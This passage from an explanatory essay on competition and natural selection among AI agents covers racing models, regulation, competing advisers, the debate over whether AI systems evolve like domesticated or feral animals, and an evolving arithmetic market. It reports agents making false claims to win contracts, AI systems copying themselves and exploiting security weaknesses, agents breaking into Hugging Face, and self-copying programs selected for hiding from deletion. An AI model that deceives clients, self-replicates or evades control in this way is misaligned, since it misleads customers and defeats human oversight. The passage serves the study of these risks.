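Before any rewriting, these agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so the rewriting strengthened an existing habit. The starting win rates are also hard to interpret. They match the rates for contests in which each side made a single proposal, where neither bidder won more than 12% of the time even though the client was supposed to choose one of the two. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than the new instructions.

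Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its former state after a small invasion by another type. Testing this would require adding a few honest bidders to a deceptive population and checking whether they die out, but the experiment instead gave each agent one round of rewriting.

In a smaller test with three of the models, the researchers advised some agents to win without lying and others to use deception. Gemini won every contract after the honest advice, but it still made false claims in about 40% of its turns, and made more of them per session than agents given no such advice. When agents used their new instructions in nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won all of them after the deceptive advice, while Qwen won only 67% after the honest advice. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers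 more easily between tasks. This is plausible, since promising whatever the client asks for works in any contest where nobody checks the promises.

The honest advice warned that being caught would ruin the agent's reputation, but nobody in the simulation checked, and no client ever learned that a shop had missed its launch. The experiment shows what an agent may learn when clients choose only on bids, which describes some markets fairly well but not those with repeat business.

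### When rivals drop their restraints

A firm that notices its agent misleading people could retrain it, test it for longer or limit what it can do. All of these cost money that a rival may not spend.

Suppose two firms share a market worth $100 million a year, and that restraints cost a firm $10 million. A firm that relaxes them saves this money and, if its rival does not follow, takes 70% of the market because its agents are faster and promise more. It also expects to lose $15 million to accidents and lawsuits. Its yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

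| | Rival keeps restraints | Rival relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps restraints | 40 | 20 |
| Firm relaxes them | 55 | 35 |

Relaxing brings in $15 million more whatever the rival does, so both firms relax and each ends up with $35 million instead of $40 million. The table leaves out harm to other people, which would make the result worse.

An expected penalty of more than $15 million would reverse the incentive. If regulators caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to exceed $30 million. The firms might also manage without a regulator by threatening to retaliate, as the two kettle shops did, provided that they value next year's profit at least 0.75 times as much as this year's. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and expects to compete with it again next year. Both conditions may fail if the first firm to reach some goal wins the market permanently.

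### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

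Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind and expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good result. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Enmity of 1 raises that chance to 70%.

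Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the leading team's lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/11 when there are ten. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra teams and enmity are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill.

Its most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. If two teams with enmity of 0.5 don't know their own capability or their rival's, both take every precaution, because the harm from cutting safety outweighs the better chance of winning. If both capabilities are public, the leader can take every precaution only when it is far ahead, and the average chance of disaster is about 42%. This is a reason not to publish how close the race is, but it doesn't apply to each team's precautions, which the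 teams would need to know to agree on restraint.

The model has no regulator, but a regulator might try to change two of its variables. Sharing the winner's gains would lower enmity between the teams, and merging teams would leave fewer of them. The model also treats the race as a single contest, whereas firms that sell agents mostly compete month after month.

### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) turned the race into an evolutionary model with many rounds, where firms tend to copy more successful firms. A careful firm pays for safety in every round, while a careless one develops s times as fast but has a probability p of losing everything. Some firms are always careful, some are always careless, and some start careful and then copy their rival's last choice.

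If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two careful firms can each expect half of the prize. Two careless firms also split it, but they finish sooner, and the model counts this as s times the payoff per round. If a careless firm meets a careful one, it takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes, and the careful firm gets nothing. For s = 1.5, each firm's payoff as a share of the prize is:

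| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless firm against a careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At 60% the firms face the same trap as in the table of profits. When p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, the firms are better off if all of them are careful than if all are careless. But carefulness spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. This second boundary comes from comparing how a careful and a careless firm would do if half of their rivals were careful and half careless.

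Regulation therefore helps in short races when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, firms choose to be careful anyway. Below 33%, Han and colleagues argue that enforcing safety would reduce welfare by delaying something valuable. The range in which regulation helps widens with more than two firms, because a single careless firm is enough to win the race.

In long races, regular income matters more than the prize, the chance of being caught matters more than speed, and careful firms usually do well. In some cases firms become more careful than is best for them as a group, and Han and colleagues argue that regulators should then encourage risk-taking.

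These recommendations depend on the model's measure of welfare, the average payoff of the firms in the race. Even a version in which firms share the damage from a disaster leaves out harm to anyone else. If customers or bystanders bear some of the damage, the 33% boundary is too high, and regulation would help at lower risks. The model also overstates the advantage of carelessness, because it assumes that a careful firm gets nothing even if its rival's project collapses. If the careful firm took the whole prize in that case, the 78% boundary would fall to about 54%.

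### Several imperfect advisers

Competition can also work in the customer's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI advisers, none well aligned with her. The paper proves that she can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser if some weighted mix of the advisers' interests comes close to her own.

Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each adviser wants the patient to recover but also wants to sell its own company's drug. Suppose an adviser values such a sale as much as 40 points of benefit to the patient:

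| | Benefit to patient | Value to A's adviser | Value to B's adviser | Average of the two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70 | 110 | 70 | 90 |
| Drug B | 60 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

Both advisers are badly biased, but their average is exactly 20 points above the patient's benefit for each drug. Adding the same amount to both drugs does not change which one ranks higher, so the average ranks them as the doctor would.

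In general, write u(a, y) for the user's benefit when she takes action a and the true state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for adviser i's benefit. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε is the remaining misalignment, which is zero for the two drugs. Now add an unbranded drug that no adviser's company sells. The average no longer overstates its benefit by 20 points, and the best choice of constant leaves ε at 10.

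The three main theorems concern equilibria, in which no adviser could gain by changing how it gives advice. They differ in how the user consults her advisers:

- She talks to all of them and acts on what she learns. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action, given everything that she and the advisers know, she gets within 2ε of what that adviser would give her.
- She tells each adviser honestly what she currently expects from each action, and then usually but not always picks the one that looks best. She still does nearly as well as with full information if the conversations are long enough and her knowledge and the advisers' largely overlap. The shortfall depends on ε, on the error left after the conversations and on how often she picks a worse action.
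- She tests the advisers and then uses only the best one. She gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, with no further assumption about who knows what.

### Why competition brings out the truth

A courtroom example from Collina and colleagues shows why the advisers have to respond to each other. Of 90 defendants, 60 are guilty. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores the same as the judge when the verdict is guilty and 0 otherwise. The defence lawyer scores the same as the judge when the verdict is not guilty and 0 otherwise. The two lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

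Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because most defendants are guilty and a judge with no further information would convict them all. The defence lawyer labels all 30 innocent defendants innocent, along with 30 of the guilty ones. The judge knows that this label is right only half the time, but in Collina and colleagues' example acquits when guilt and innocence are equally likely. Thirty guilty people go free, and the judge averages 1.67 out of a possible 2, even after hearing both lawyers.

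But if the prosecutor knows what the defence is doing, revealing the truth raises convictions from 30 to 60 and the prosecutor's total score from 60 to 120. The judge then gets every case right, and the defence lawyer can do nothing to hide the facts.

The proof of the general result uses the same idea. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to the advice that is best for the user, so a weighted average of their gains from switching cannot be positive. That average nearly equals the user's own gain from the switch, so she must already be close to her best result. The condition introduces an error of up to ε on each side of the comparison, so the total error is at most 2ε.

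Collina and colleagues also checked whether such mixes are easy to find. They gave a language model 100 rewordings of one prompt and had it score 1,000 ethical scenarios with each. Measured against the model's answers to the original prompt, the best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single version. For film ratings, measured against real viewers' averages, the mix cut the error by more than 70%. The weights matter, because a simple average of all 100 versions did worse on films than the best single version. In the theorems, the user never has to work out the weights, because competition replaces that step.

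### Comparing advice and undoing actions

These theorems don't contradict *Moloch's Bargain* or the bidding experiment, because they assume a much better informed customer. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user understands how each adviser behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says. The client in Ying's experiment could judge the bidders only by their own claims. Real customers are probably somewhere between the two. The employees in Anthropic's trading experiment were closer to Ying's client, since they barely noticed when a weaker model represented them.

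The condition also fails if all the advisers share a bias, such as wanting the user to keep talking to them, because no weighted average of their preferences can remove it. Adding advisers helps only if the new ones don't share the bias, and Ross and colleagues' trading study suggests that models from different companies may differ less than one would hope.

Collina and colleagues list further limits. Finding an equilibrium is very hard even in simpler games, and the user would also have to do demanding reasoning. Each adviser has to commit to a way of responding, which suits a model with fixed weights better than an agent that keeps learning. The analysis covers only one user, or several with identical interests. Competition would also help a user who wants a more persuasive lie to tell her own customers.

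The largest difference is between agents that advise and agents that act. A doctor can read two recommendations, ask each adviser to criticise the other, and reject the worse one before it does any harm, so one good adviser may be enough if she can recognise it. But once an agent has wired money abroad or deleted the only copy of a database, another agent's better judgment comes too late. A single bad agent may therefore cause harm that the others can't undo. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1% chance of doing something irreversible in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did.

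For some actions, an agent can go back to giving advice instead of acting on its own. For example, it can propose a payment and wait while another agent, preferably from a different company, checks for problems and a person decides whether to approve it. This restores the comparison that the theorems depend on, but it also slows the agent down, and slower firms tend to lose in the race that Han and colleagues describe.

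## Whether deployed AI systems undergo natural selection

When a careful firm loses its customers to a faster rival, its agents may disappear with it. That resembles natural selection, but natural selection needs more than winners and losers. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
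- Differential fitness: some variants survive and multiply faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, so software can meet them too. An AI agent might pass on its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model), notes it keeps between tasks, or text that other agents read.

| What passes on | How variants arise | How later agents get it | Why one version might spread |
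|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training and fine-tuning | Firms copy the model or train it further | Customers and firms choose it |
| System prompt | A person or a model rewrites it | New agents start with it | Deployers reuse the profitable ones |
| Memory file | The agent adds notes as it works | A successor loads the file | The notes help with the next task |
| Shared text | Agents post and edit it | Other agents read it and act on it | Agents read and repeat it more often |

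Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that the central equation for the evolution of traits, the Price equation, does not refer to biology either. Let zᵢ be some trait of agent i, such as its accuracy, and let wᵢ be the number of agents in the next generation that descend from it. Write w̄ for the average of wᵢ, and Δzᵢ for the difference between an agent and its average descendant. The population's average trait then changes by

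Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ)/w̄ + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)/w̄

The covariance term measures the effect of selection. It is zero if all agents are alike or all leave the same number of descendants. The other term measures changes that occur during copying.

Suppose a firm runs ten agents. Five are careful and answer 90% of questions correctly, and five are hasty and answer 10% correctly, so the average is 50%. The hasty ones are cheaper, so the firm replaces each of them with three copies and each careful one with a single copy. Average accuracy falls to 30%. But if whoever rewrites the prompts also adds "check your work", and this raises every copy's accuracy by five points, the average falls only to 35%. Comparing just the first and last averages would then underestimate the effect of selection, because they differ by 15 points and selection alone lowered accuracy by 20.

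### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and individuals will want different agents, which provides variation. Developers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before, so even a model trained from scratch inherits much from earlier ones. Some agents will spread faster because they are more useful, or only seem to be. Agents that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer.

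People could in principle override this selection, but Hendrycks expects competition to weaken their control. If an agent has written successful advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, its firm may save time by asking only for "a new campaign". Firms that keep checking everything fall behind. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. It may rarely use the extra options, but it does better when it uses them. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI agents could eventually pass within minutes, so even a small advantage could add up quickly.

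Cooperation in nature is a challenge to the second premise. Animals and people often help those who can return the favour, but Hendrycks expects humans to have little to offer far more capable AI systems. Natural selection can also favour helping relatives. In the standard formula, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the relative's gain, c is the helper's loss, and r is how closely the two are related. Copies of one model are about as closely related as two agents can be, and humans are not related to them, so this kind of selection would encourage AI systems to favour each other over people.

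Hendrycks also does not want to rely on intelligent systems becoming moral. For that to work, moral truths would have to exist and be discoverable by reason, AI systems would have to choose to act on them, and the results would have to be good for humans.

These points apply most strongly once people no longer decide which agents to copy. While people still decide, an agent can spread by serving people who are unrelated to it and can repay it only by copying it. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first, especially on competition leaving people little real choice.

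### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke does not plan this. The behaviour evolved because flukes that did it left more offspring.

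Under this broad definition, Hendrycks says, an AI system that automates a task and leaves a worker without a job often behaves selfishly. The same system may be doing exactly what its principal wants, so an agent can be directly aligned and still selfish in the evolutionary sense.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say that an AI agent that understands its own situation is selfish to the extent that its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. They warn against confusing this kind of selfishness with the metaphorical kind attributed to genes. It is technically correct to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by making the dogs cute, but that is no reason to fear the dogs.

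An agent's motive may matter little to the people it harms, but it matters much more to anyone trying to stop it. A system that only has a harmful habit will keep to that habit while its developers work on removing it, whereas a system that wants to survive may look for new ways to stop them. Evidence that selection produces harmful habits is therefore not yet evidence that it produces a desire to survive.

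### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard the conditions as a bare minimum. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. AI development differs considerably from the textbook case because firms borrow ideas from one another, which tangles lines of descent, and because engineers make large, planned changes, while changes in nature are mostly small and random.

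Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to whether an intelligent agent guides the selection. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has often produced meekness and obedience, because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept those dogs from reproducing. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI systems are domesticated. For example, GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild.

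Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich deny, however, that selection pushes towards selfishness regardless of what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition takes the choice away from the breeders. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because customers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has far more uses and is harder to understand, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

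The comparison with airlines works best for harms that people notice, such as plane crashes. In the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, the client never learned which claims were false, so it could not select against them.

An intelligent agent might also work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so this scenario does not explain how selfishness arose. To count as Darwinian, the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection creates selfish AI. It is less reassuring about selfish AI in general, because a training error could create the motive, which would then persist if selection failed to remove it.

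Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. They think selection could then produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They consider this a grave danger, but do not think AI systems are in this situation today.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worrying account, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. The abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments with very simple programs suggest what could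 happen in an ecosystem scenario. In Tierra, a simulated world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and so did parasites of those parasites.

The distinction is almost the same as the one between domesticated and feral systems, but Müller and his two co-authors think that breeding can also undermine control. Farmers can select cows for milk without making them harder to fence in, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may affect whether people can control the result. They also expect imperfect control to be self-defeating. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", because any gap favours systems that can slip through it, much as antibiotics favour resistant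 bacteria.

Suppose a million self-copying programs are loose on the internet, and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hiding ones. If both kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps, the ratio of hiding to ordinary programs rises fiftyfold with each sweep. After three sweeps, 93% of the surviving programs are hiding ones.

The sweeps may still succeed. If the hidden programs less than double between sweeps, deleting half of them each time will eventually eliminate them. Imperfect control can therefore work if it removes even the most elusive variant faster than that variant can multiply. However, an even more elusive variant may appear before the sweeps have finished.

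Boudry answers the trio's objections in detail in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He later published a condensed version as a comment in the same journal as their paper. To the point about cognitive ability, he replies that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them any harder to control. This shows that skill does not automatically bring a desire to escape, but it shows less about general agents. A chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that can write code and use the internet could act on such a desire if it ever acquired one.

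The trio also object that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and users may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish. Someone who breeds an agent for fraud may do great harm, but the harm comes from that person's aims.

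The domestication argument leaves out harm that no breeder intends. Each firm may want only cheaper answers, and the market may still fill up with agents that nobody would have chosen to build. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they prefer. The protection domestication offers therefore depends on how much the breeders notice as well as on what they want.

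### How close is the danger?

In his published comment, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but calls Müller and his co-authors' assessment of how close it is "overstated". One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions produce further versions. Müller and his co-authors see the system as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry says it is still breeding because humans chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed.

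Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stress that breeders will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent has a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If a million copies of the agent then each do ten tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day.

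They also report that AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, in some cases without explicit prompting, and that other systems made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Because society could collapse as a result, they want regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

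Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this kind of precaution ignores the benefits people lose when they delay a technology, although he is open to regulating catastrophic risks. He adds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genetics. This is true, but developers who miss a rare fault in an AI system may then release a million copies of that system, which breeders did not do with a dog.

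Boudry also argues that apparent deception by a language model is unlike deception in nature. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That seems right for a model that nobody updates. But El and Zou trained models on the messages that won over an audience, and this kind of training passes on false claims that persuade people. It selects for that behaviour even if the model has no stake in the outcome.

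The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, in which well-aligned AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that in practice regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing a whole deployment's capacity to evolve, in addition to testing the model inside it.

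### An evolving market for arithmetic

Most of this debate relies on analogies with animals. Pilgrim and colleagues instead deliberately set up a small market that met Lewontin's conditions. Its 20 agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 units for each mistake. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a short piece of text) of output. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new one took its place. Sonnet wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting, "with variation", the prompt of a survivor picked at random from the five most profitable.

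The payment rules put most of the original agents at risk. About 37% of first-round answers were correct. In the market with fines, where an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, this meant an average loss of 215 units per round. In the market that charged for tokens, any agent that used fewer than 100 tokens made a profit, but the average agent used 309 and lost 209 units.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version without money ten times. In each round of the neutral version, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

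| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents were not told how the payments worked, whether their answers were correct or that they could go bankrupt, and they kept no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told the rules either. The agents therefore could not have been scheming to cut their costs. In the market that charged for tokens, prompts that happened to discourage agents from writing out their working survived more often, and by the end they contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

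The charge applied only to length, but accuracy fell too because the two are correlated traits. Sonnet does long multiplication more reliably when it writes out the steps, so a prompt that forbids the steps shortens its answers but also makes more of them wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because this link was already well known, but links between other traits may be much harder to foresee.

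### Why the neutral runs matter

The neutral runs help show how much of the change came from selection. When Sonnet rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add detail and encourage thoroughness, which would raise accuracy even if nobody favoured accurate agents. This effect is the copying term in the Price equation. Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%, but the runs varied so much that the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rise could be due to chance or to a real bias in the rewriting.

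Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final round of each market with the final round of the neutral runs. Accuracy was significantly higher with fines, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower with a charge for tokens. The researchers could attribute every change to selection except the longer answers in the market with fines. If the rewriting does tend to increase accuracy, it would have partly offset the effect of the charge for tokens, so the fall in accuracy from 37% to 10% would understate the effect of selection.

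The experiment shows that selection can change a population of language-model agents within 25 rounds. It also weakens the comparison with domestication, because people designed this market and controlled all the copying, yet the market produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. However, no customer ever checked an answer. A real firm would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong so often, so the result applies best to work that buyers can't easily verify or don't bother to.

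The experiment provides little evidence about selfish motives. The evolved agents took payment for useless answers, which resembles selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, but they had no goal of surviving. They also never traded or communicated with one another, and all ran on the same model.

### Cooperation across generations

In an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), agents did affect one another. They played a donor game, in which a player can give up some of its resources so that another player gains. After each of ten generations, the best-scoring half survived. New agents then received advice from the survivors and wrote their own strategies.

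The same procedure increased cooperation among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased it among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase it among those built on Gemini 1.5. Selection for high scores therefore doesn't have to make agents less cooperative, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the starting model. But these agents knew the rules and could plan. The study also had no neutral runs, so Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that some models tend to write more generous strategies each time, regardless of which agents survive.

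### When agents direct their own evolution

Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, which would then no longer be blind. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model the effect of this by comparing natural selection on fixed behaviour with two faster processes. In the first, agents learn and pass on what they have learned. In the second, called agent-directed evolution, agents also decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate them, and keep the best.

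Suppose that each week market conditions suit either bold or cautious trading agents. Those that suit the week each leave the same number of copies, m, and the rest go bankrupt. Bold trading succeeds in a share p of weeks. If a share f of a family of agents is bold, its expected logarithmic growth per week is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. If bold trading succeeds in 80% of weeks, the best family is 80% bold, whereas a family of only bold agents dies out in the first week that suits caution. Any other mix costs the family

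p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in growth per week. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. Statisticians know the same expression as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a family that is half bold, the loss is 0.19, which means that it typically grows about 18% less each week than the best family.

With natural selection alone, the speed of adaptation depends on how rare the best behaviour is at the start. A family with the ideal mix, competing against half-bold families, would typically take about 24 weeks to grow from 1% of the population to half of it, and about 72 weeks if it began as one in a million. With inherited learning, the speed no longer depends on that initial rarity. If every generation closes half of the remaining gap to the ideal mix, a half-bold family is 78% bold after four weeks, even if no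 family started with the right mix. Trying more variants speeds up adaptation further, though Lo and Zhao find that the gain is much smaller for hard problems.

The danger is that agents may misjudge which variant is best. Suppose their evaluation wrongly favours families that are 30% bold. The same learning then takes the half-bold family almost to 30% in four weeks. Its score improves every week, while its typical growth falls to 41% below the best family's. Trying more variants would only speed up this shift. Natural selection might eventually correct the mistake, since families with a better mix grow faster, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

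This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that planned evolution need not produce selfishness, since the agents in the model have no selfish motives. It also means that replacing blind selection with intelligent search offers no protection by itself. Much depends on who writes the test and on whether anyone compares its scores with real results.

### Aims that spread through shared text

So far, inheritance has mostly meant that a new agent starts from an old one's weights, prompt or advice. Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other while they work. In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chassang takes the incident as evidence that aims can spread between agents through the text they share.

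An agent that adopts an aim from another agent's note has inherited that aim, even though its weights and system prompt have not changed. Developers who test the model on its own would find nothing wrong. They would have to test it with the kinds of text it will read in deployment, including text written by other firms' agents.

Such an aim can keep spreading only if each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other agent on average. Suppose that each adopter writes one note, which 20 other agents read. If 4% of readers adopt the aim, each adopter produces 0.8 new ones on average, and the aim dies out after reaching about five agents in all. If 6% adopt it, each adopter produces 1.2, and the aim can keep spreading until it runs out of new readers. A small change in how readily agents adopt aims from text, or in how many agents read the same page, can therefore determine whether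 a lapse stays local or becomes general.

Boudry and Friederich consider this kind of sharing a reason to expect less natural selection, because it makes it harder to say which agent descends from which. Biologists also know that such sharing can speed up evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can acquire resistance to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. Both points can be correct, because the text itself can still vary, get copied and spread at different rates even when the agents' descent is unclear.

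One incident is evidence of transmission but cannot show selection, which would require many competing texts, some of which spread further because of the aims they contain. The process also does not favour harmful aims in particular. Agents could use the same shared pages to warn each other about a fraud, or to pass on an agreement not to deal with agents that cheat.

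## When agents enforce service to humans by refusing trade

Agents that can warn each other about cheats could also refuse to trade with any agent that neglects people. Agents that neglect people would then lose trade, and selection might favour those that serve people. Chassang studies whether such refusals could keep a population of agents aligned once humans no longer control which agents spread. In his model, "aligned" means only that an agent gives part of its output to humans.

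### The farming game

Half of the farms in Chassang's game grow barley and half grow hops. Neither crop is useful alone. After planting, each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and the two make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. In every round some farms die, and a farm's chance of winning each vacant plot is proportional to what it invested. The new farm inherits the winner's rules.

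Sharing dies out because selfish farms have more to invest in winning vacant plots. Suppose there are 100 farms, each pair trades, and every farm makes one unit of beer. Ninety generous farms send half their beer to humans and invest the rest, while ten selfish farms invest everything. The generous farms invest 45 units in total and the selfish ones invest 10, so the selfish farms win about 18% of the vacant plots despite being only 10% of the population. If 40 plots change hands each round, the selfish farms will typically be in the majority after eight rounds.

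Now suppose the generous farms refuse to trade with selfish ones. A selfish farm can trade only when it meets another selfish farm, about one time in ten, so it invests 0.1 units on average. A generous farm finds a willing partner nine times in ten and then invests half of its beer, which averages 0.45 units. The generous farms now grow and displace the selfish ones.

Human societies also exclude people who break their norms, and some theorists think this evolved because groups that enforce cooperation do better than other groups. Chassang points out that the farms gain no such advantage from enforcing generosity to humans. Beer sent to humans does nothing for the farms, so a population of only generous farms has less to invest than a selfish one. The refusals to trade therefore have to sustain a norm that leaves the whole group worse off, as well as each member.

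### Why a chain of rules unravels

The simplest generous farm shares its beer and trades with anyone. A stricter farm shares too, but refuses to trade with farms that don't. An even stricter one also refuses to trade with farms that would trade with those that don't share, and so on. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such refusals is evolutionarily stable.

The last rule in the chain is always the weak point, because no farm checks whether its partners follow it. Suppose every farm shares and refuses to trade with farms that don't. A lax farm that shares but trades with anyone loses no partners, since the others check only whether it shares. If there are a few selfish farms, the lax farm does slightly better than its neighbours because it can trade with the selfish ones too.

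So nothing drives the lax farms out, and they can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half of the population, a selfish newcomer has an advantage because it can trade with them and invest all of its beer, while a generous farm can trade with almost everyone but invests only half. Adding another rule would protect the refusals, but then nobody would check whether farms follow the new rule.

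By contrast, a population of selfish farms is stable. A newcomer that shares half its beer invests half as much as everyone else, and one that refuses to trade with selfish farms has no partners.

### A rule that protects itself

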